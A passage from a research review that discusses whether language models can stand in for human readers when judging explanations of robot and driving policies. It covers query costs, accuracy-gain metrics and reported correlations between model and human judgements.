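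Kohler and colleagues decided against language models because querying them is too slow for large experiments. LINT would need at least seven queries per policy (one explanation, one check and five attempts at rebuilding), or at least 280,000 for 40,000 policies. This would still be much easier than 11,000 hours of human tracing.

### Checking language models against people

Researchers who study explanations of language models have started using other models as readers, and they disagree about how well it works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a reader model to predict another model's answers, and measures how much explanations help:

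gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) justifies this by citing earlier evidence that such gains correlate with people's ratings of an explanation's usefulness. Ratings are a weak standard, though, because in the driving study they didn't match how well people predicted the car's behavior.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that a language model can predict a policy's behaviour without using the explanation. With a driving policy, for example, a model might correctly predict that the car will brake behind a slow lorry simply because most cars do, whatever the explanation says. Subtracting the model's accuracy without explanations corrects for this, but it can also give no credit to an explanation that would help a novice if the model could already guess the answer. Policies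 that sometimes behave strangely would make a better test.

The closest direct check comes from *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026). Fifteen people read descriptions of what a language model's training seemed to reward, and used them to score responses. A language model did the same. Over 400 judgements, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.497, so the model's scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in people's. The paper reasonably concludes that its automatic test partly captures readability. With a correlation of this size, the test might help a team discard the worst policies from a large set, but not choose between two good ones.

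Other comparisons are less encouraging. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) repeated a 30-person experiment with GPT-4o as the participant, and found signs of bias and shallow judgement that kept it from simulating people accurately. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls simulated users unreliable proxies for human ones. Its participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in each group, defined by country or by age and dialect.

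None of these comparisons involved robot policies, where differences between readers could matter even more. An engineer who has built behaviour trees for years and a warehouse worker seeing one for the first time may need different policies or displays. A single score from a language model can't be right for both, so anyone who checks such a score against people should report results for each group separately.
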